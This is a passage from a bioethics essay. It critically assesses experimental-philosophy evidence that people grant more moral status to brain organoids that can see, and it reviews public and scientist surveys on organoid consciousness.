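Ota and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They say they are interested in what people's intuitions respond to, which people often can't report, and are not arguing that a moral claim is justified because people believe it. But this makes the result harder to use as testimony, because no participant judged that seeing gives an organoid moral status. The researchers inferred that principle from a difference between groups, and the participants might reject it if asked about it.

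### Giving weight to what people judge

*Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes four ways to draw moral conclusions from data on lay judgements: parsimony, debunking, triangulation and pluralism. Ota and colleagues rely mainly on parsimony, which gives a moral claim some weight if the relevant people consistently make that judgement, though never enough to settle a question by itself.

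Earp and colleagues discuss the example of a child who will die without a tissue donation from her parent. Beverley and Beebe found that people's judgements about the parent's responsibility depended mainly on whether the parent was the only person able to help, and less on the biological relationship. Philosophers who base the responsibility on biology then need to explain why people's judgements depend more on something else. Ota and colleagues want to place a similar burden on anyone who bases moral status on valence alone.

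The weight that the effect of vision deserves depends on what "consistently" requires. *One R or the other*, which applies the four approaches to animal research, reserves parsimony for judgements that pass tests of validity, robustness and reliability across trials, measures and manipulations. By this standard, the effect of vision does not yet deserve much weight, because it comes from one experiment with one neutral experience.

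Some critics distrust the whole approach. Goldenberg (2005), in *Evidence-based ethics*, objects that a movement to base ethics on evidence replaces moral argument with statistics. Earp and colleagues consider the related worry that parsimony turns ethics into a popularity contest. They reply that a common judgement is only one consideration among others, and that it shifts the burden of proof to those who would ignore it. This answer is reasonable if the burden is light. A philosopher who has argued at length that beings without feelings have no interests has already partly met it.

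### Explaining the judgement away

Debunking a judgement means showing that something morally irrelevant influenced it, which is a reason to give it less weight. In an experiment by Earp and others, all participants watched the same video of a child having a finger pricked. Those told that the child was called Samuel rated the pain as worse than those told that the child was called Samantha. Earp and colleagues treat this as a bias that should make us distrust judgements that boys and girls need different pain treatment for comparable injuries.

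In both this experiment and the one on vision, one detail of a description changed a group's average rating. We call the effect of the name a bias because we already believe that a child's name has nothing to do with how much a finger-prick hurts. Someone who thinks only valence counts will say the same about sight, but that is what the two sides disagree about. A fair debunking argument has to appeal to a factor that both sides consider irrelevant. For example, if the effect disappeared when the descriptions said "see" instead of "feel", both could agree that the original wording had misled people. Ota and colleagues mention another possibility, that participants wrongly took the seeing organoid to be aware of itself.

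Ignorance is another possible ground for debunking, and researchers can test for it. Lay people tend to say that a doctor who ends treatment "kills" a patient who wanted to live but "lets die" a patient who wanted to die. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues put such cases to doctors, medical students and lay people, and all three groups gave very similar answers, which suggests that the lay answers don't come from misunderstanding the medicine. Researchers could give the organoid descriptions to philosophers of mind, who are used to separating experience from valence. If sight affected their ratings as much as other people's, it would be harder to blame the effect on confusion. If sight made no difference to their ratings, that would be some evidence of confusion, although philosophers may also have talked themselves out of a sound intuition.

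### Reconciling or accepting disagreement

Triangulation is for cases in which experts disagree with the public or with each other. The aim is to revise one or both sides' conclusions until they fit together. Roseanna Sommers, for instance, found that lay people tend to think someone can give valid consent despite being deceived, whereas the law treats such consent as invalid in areas such as medicine. Earp and colleagues suggest that courts could explain the legal concept to jurors, that lawmakers could change it, or that both the legal and lay concepts could be revised.

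A compromise might give the seeing organoid a weak moral claim. Any serious medical purpose would outweigh this claim, but it would still count against destroying the organoid for no reason. This would fit Chalmers's tentative view that such a being has partial moral status. It would also fit the survey, in which people were much more willing to approve of research than of destruction without a stated purpose. Smithies would have to give up more, because he thinks the organoid has no claim.

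Ota and colleagues say they use triangulation when they weigh an organoid's moral status against the benefits of research, but that seems closer to ordinary moral reasoning, in which one person balances two considerations. Triangulation also requires finding out where groups disagree and checking that their judgements are reliable. Otherwise, as Richard Brandt warned, we may only be reshuffling our prejudices.

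Pluralists give comparable weight to conflicting judgements when each seems reliable and there is no good reason to revise either. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika asked people at what stage of dying they would want doctors to declare them dead. The answers varied widely, and most matched one of three definitions of death that bioethicists already discuss. Neiders and Dranseika argue that a pluralist policy, which lets people choose a definition within reason, matches lay thinking best. Anyone who already accepts such a policy could use the answers to help decide which definitions to offer.

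This solution is harder to apply to organoids. My choice of a definition of death mainly affects me, whereas a laboratory that destroys an organoid settles the matter for everyone, including those who think the organoid had a claim to protection. Cell donors, however, can choose for themselves. According to Inarimori and colleagues, 36% of respondents in a Japanese survey refused broad consent, which covers a wide range of future studies, when they learned that their cells might become brain organoids. Masanori Kataoka, one of the researchers, recommends asking donors about each project, which he says "respects the moral view of the donor" (Hiroshima University, *Japanese public show major reservations to cell donation*). A donor who thinks that any experience counts morally could then refuse to contribute to an organoid that might see, though this would not tell us whether the organoid has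 moral status.

Ota and colleagues suggest that they could develop a pluralist argument from the possibility that people value both consciousness and valence. But someone who values both holds a single consistent view. Pluralism as Earp and colleagues describe it becomes relevant only if some people think that sight counts and others think that it doesn't, and group averages can't show whether people disagree in this way.

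### Should principles outweigh intuitions?

Peter Singer has argued that we should judge a moral view by whether it agrees with general principles, and give those principles more weight than intuitions about particular cases when the two conflict. If he is right, and a good argument shows that only valence matters, a slight reluctance to destroy organoids that can see is no reason to doubt that conclusion.

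Ota and colleagues answer that the relevant principles are the Neutral View and the Positive View. Since philosophers support both with intuitions about particular cases, they can't use either principle to dismiss other people's intuitions about similar cases.

This is a good answer to Lee but a weaker one to Singer, whose argument that a being without suffering or enjoyment has no interests doesn't start from an intuition about a light-only creature. One could reply that we find his argument convincing only because we already think such a creature has nothing at stake, so it depends on intuitions about cases too. But this reply shows only that we can't exclude these intuitions, not how much weight to give a small average difference when it conflicts with a principle that explains many of our other judgements.

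Ota and colleagues also consider the objection that different cases produce conflicting intuitions. They note that Shepherd, after considering a range of cases, concluded in 2018 that moral status depends on valence. They respond that a critic must explain why the other intuitions deserve priority, and suggest that one possible reason is that those intuitions fit better with our other beliefs. Nobody knows yet whether they do, because nearly all of these cases have been tried only on philosophers.

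### From valuable experience to moral status

Even if consciousness is valuable, it doesn't follow that a conscious organoid has moral status. The Positive View is a claim about the value of experiences, so a conclusion about how to treat the organoid needs a further premise.

Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that pleasure and suffering are good or bad in themselves. On her account, a being that can have such states is a bearer of value and therefore has value itself, which implies that it has some moral status. She adds that this may be less than full moral status, and that beings without consciousness might have moral status for other reasons.

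Having valuable states may not make an entity valuable. A gallery contains valuable paintings, but we owe nothing to the gallery for its own sake. Kreitmair could reply that an experience is tied to its subject much more closely than a painting is to a building, because an experience cannot exist without someone who has it. That is true, but, as Smithies argues, an experience could still be valuable without being good for the one who has it.

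The argument also starts from pleasure and suffering, so it doesn't cover an organoid that feels neither. Kreitmair then treats consciousness in general as sufficient for some moral status. To include the seeing organoid, she would need to add that experience without valence is valuable too, which Lee and Nagel disagree about.

The distinction between value and moral status matters when an entity can be replaced. A laboratory might destroy a seeing organoid and immediately grow an identical one. If all that matters is how much experience the world contains, the laboratory has done nothing to regret. But if the first organoid had moral status, there was a reason not to destroy it, and growing a second doesn't cancel that reason. Researchers could describe this replacement to survey participants. Those who object to it as strongly as they object to destruction without replacement are probably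 not thinking only about the amount of experience.

### When the public may be mistaken

Ota and colleagues think their finding is useful even if people's intuitions are wrong. If only valence counts, destroying an organoid that sees but has no feelings is morally insignificant. The public may still object, and scientists who ignore the objection could lose people's trust and slow their own field. This gives scientists a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the organoid's interests. The reason is modest on present evidence, because participants on average accepted research on every kind of organoid they read about.

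Ota and colleagues argue that if organoids can never be conscious, we should actively play down the issue, because it would be making people wary for no good reason. Acting on this argument would require knowing that conscious organoids are impossible, and nobody knows that. The experiment also provides no evidence that the participants were mistaken about real organoids. The researchers asked them to imagine a future organoid with certain sensations, and someone can object to destroying one while knowing that none exists.

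### How worried are people about consciousness?

Interviews suggest that the possibility of consciousness in organoids worries people. Inarimori and colleagues report that 28 Dutch patients and lay people named it among their main concerns, and that 60 American patients and parents of patients generally supported organoid research but also raised the issue. Small interview studies can show that a concern exists, but not how common it is or how it compares with others.

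According to Inarimori and colleagues, respondents to a Japanese survey by Sawai, Koike and Kataoka (2025), in *Human brain organoid research*, were most concerned about unanticipated risks, followed by commercialisation, reproductive cloning and then consciousness. The ranking may understate concern about consciousness, because Inarimori and colleagues describe "unanticipated risks" as a broad category that includes what organoids might experience. A respondent who feared that an organoid would unexpectedly suffer could have counted that as an unanticipated risk. Inarimori and colleagues also warn that lay people may confuse consciousness with other things, such as neural activity.

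Cate, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,030 American adults in September 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes about human brain organoids*. The introductory text described transplanting organoids into mice and linking them to computers. Neither that text nor the questions mentioned consciousness or pain, so the results can't show where consciousness ranks.

| Statement about organoids | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
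|---|---|---|---|
| I support research that involves them | 58.8% | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| Using them will have harmful unintended consequences | 50.6% | 31.5% | 17.9% |
| Using them will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 43.1% | 26.8% | 30.1% |
| Using them will make it too difficult to say what is human | 39.6% | 26.5% | 34.0% |
| It is wrong to create them, whatever the benefits | 31.1% | 27.0% | 41.9% |

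Some respondents may have had consciousness in mind when they agreed that organoids cross a boundary, but others may have been thinking of mice with human brain tissue. Many people evidently have moral concerns that don't depend on what an organoid feels. Cate and colleagues also asked what future public debates should focus on. On average, respondents ranked scientific facts first and the public's values fifth out of six, ahead of only economic potential. So the public may not want its moral reactions to be the main consideration, although 84% thought it at least somewhat important to involve citizens in developing organoids.

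### What scientists think, and what should trigger protection

Lavazza and Chinaia (2023) interviewed 21 organoid researchers, whose main concerns were donors' consent and communication with the public. Ota and colleagues report that between 4 and 9 of these researchers doubted that organoids would ever become conscious, while between 10 and 16 thought that detecting consciousness would affect how we may use organoids. Ota and colleagues take this as a sign that experts and lay people may respond to consciousness in similar ways.

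Drawing on this study and two others, however, Inarimori and colleagues describe scientists as sceptical that organoids will ever be conscious or that consciousness would change their moral status. The two accounts are compatible, because a scientist might want stricter rules for conscious organoids as a precaution against pain, or to reassure the public, without thinking that consciousness itself confers moral status.

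For now, Inarimori and colleagues want policy to concentrate on consent, commercialisation, data governance and misuse. They also recommend rules that would increase protection if scientists found good evidence of morally relevant experience in organoids. In one passage they tie this increase to signs of "sentience or pain", and in another to markers of consciousness. An organoid whose only experience was visual would qualify under the second criterion but not the first.

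Regulators might not be able to apply the first rule. Kreitmair explains that organoids have no behaviour we could interpret, so we would have to infer consciousness from neural activity. One existing measure, the perturbational complexity index, records the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. It reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients, but it doesn't measure whether their experiences are pleasant or painful. If a similar test someday indicated that an organoid was conscious, someone who cares only about valence would also have a reason to protect it, because it might be in pain. The disagreement would affect policy only once scientists could show that the organoid had experiences and that none of them felt good or bad.
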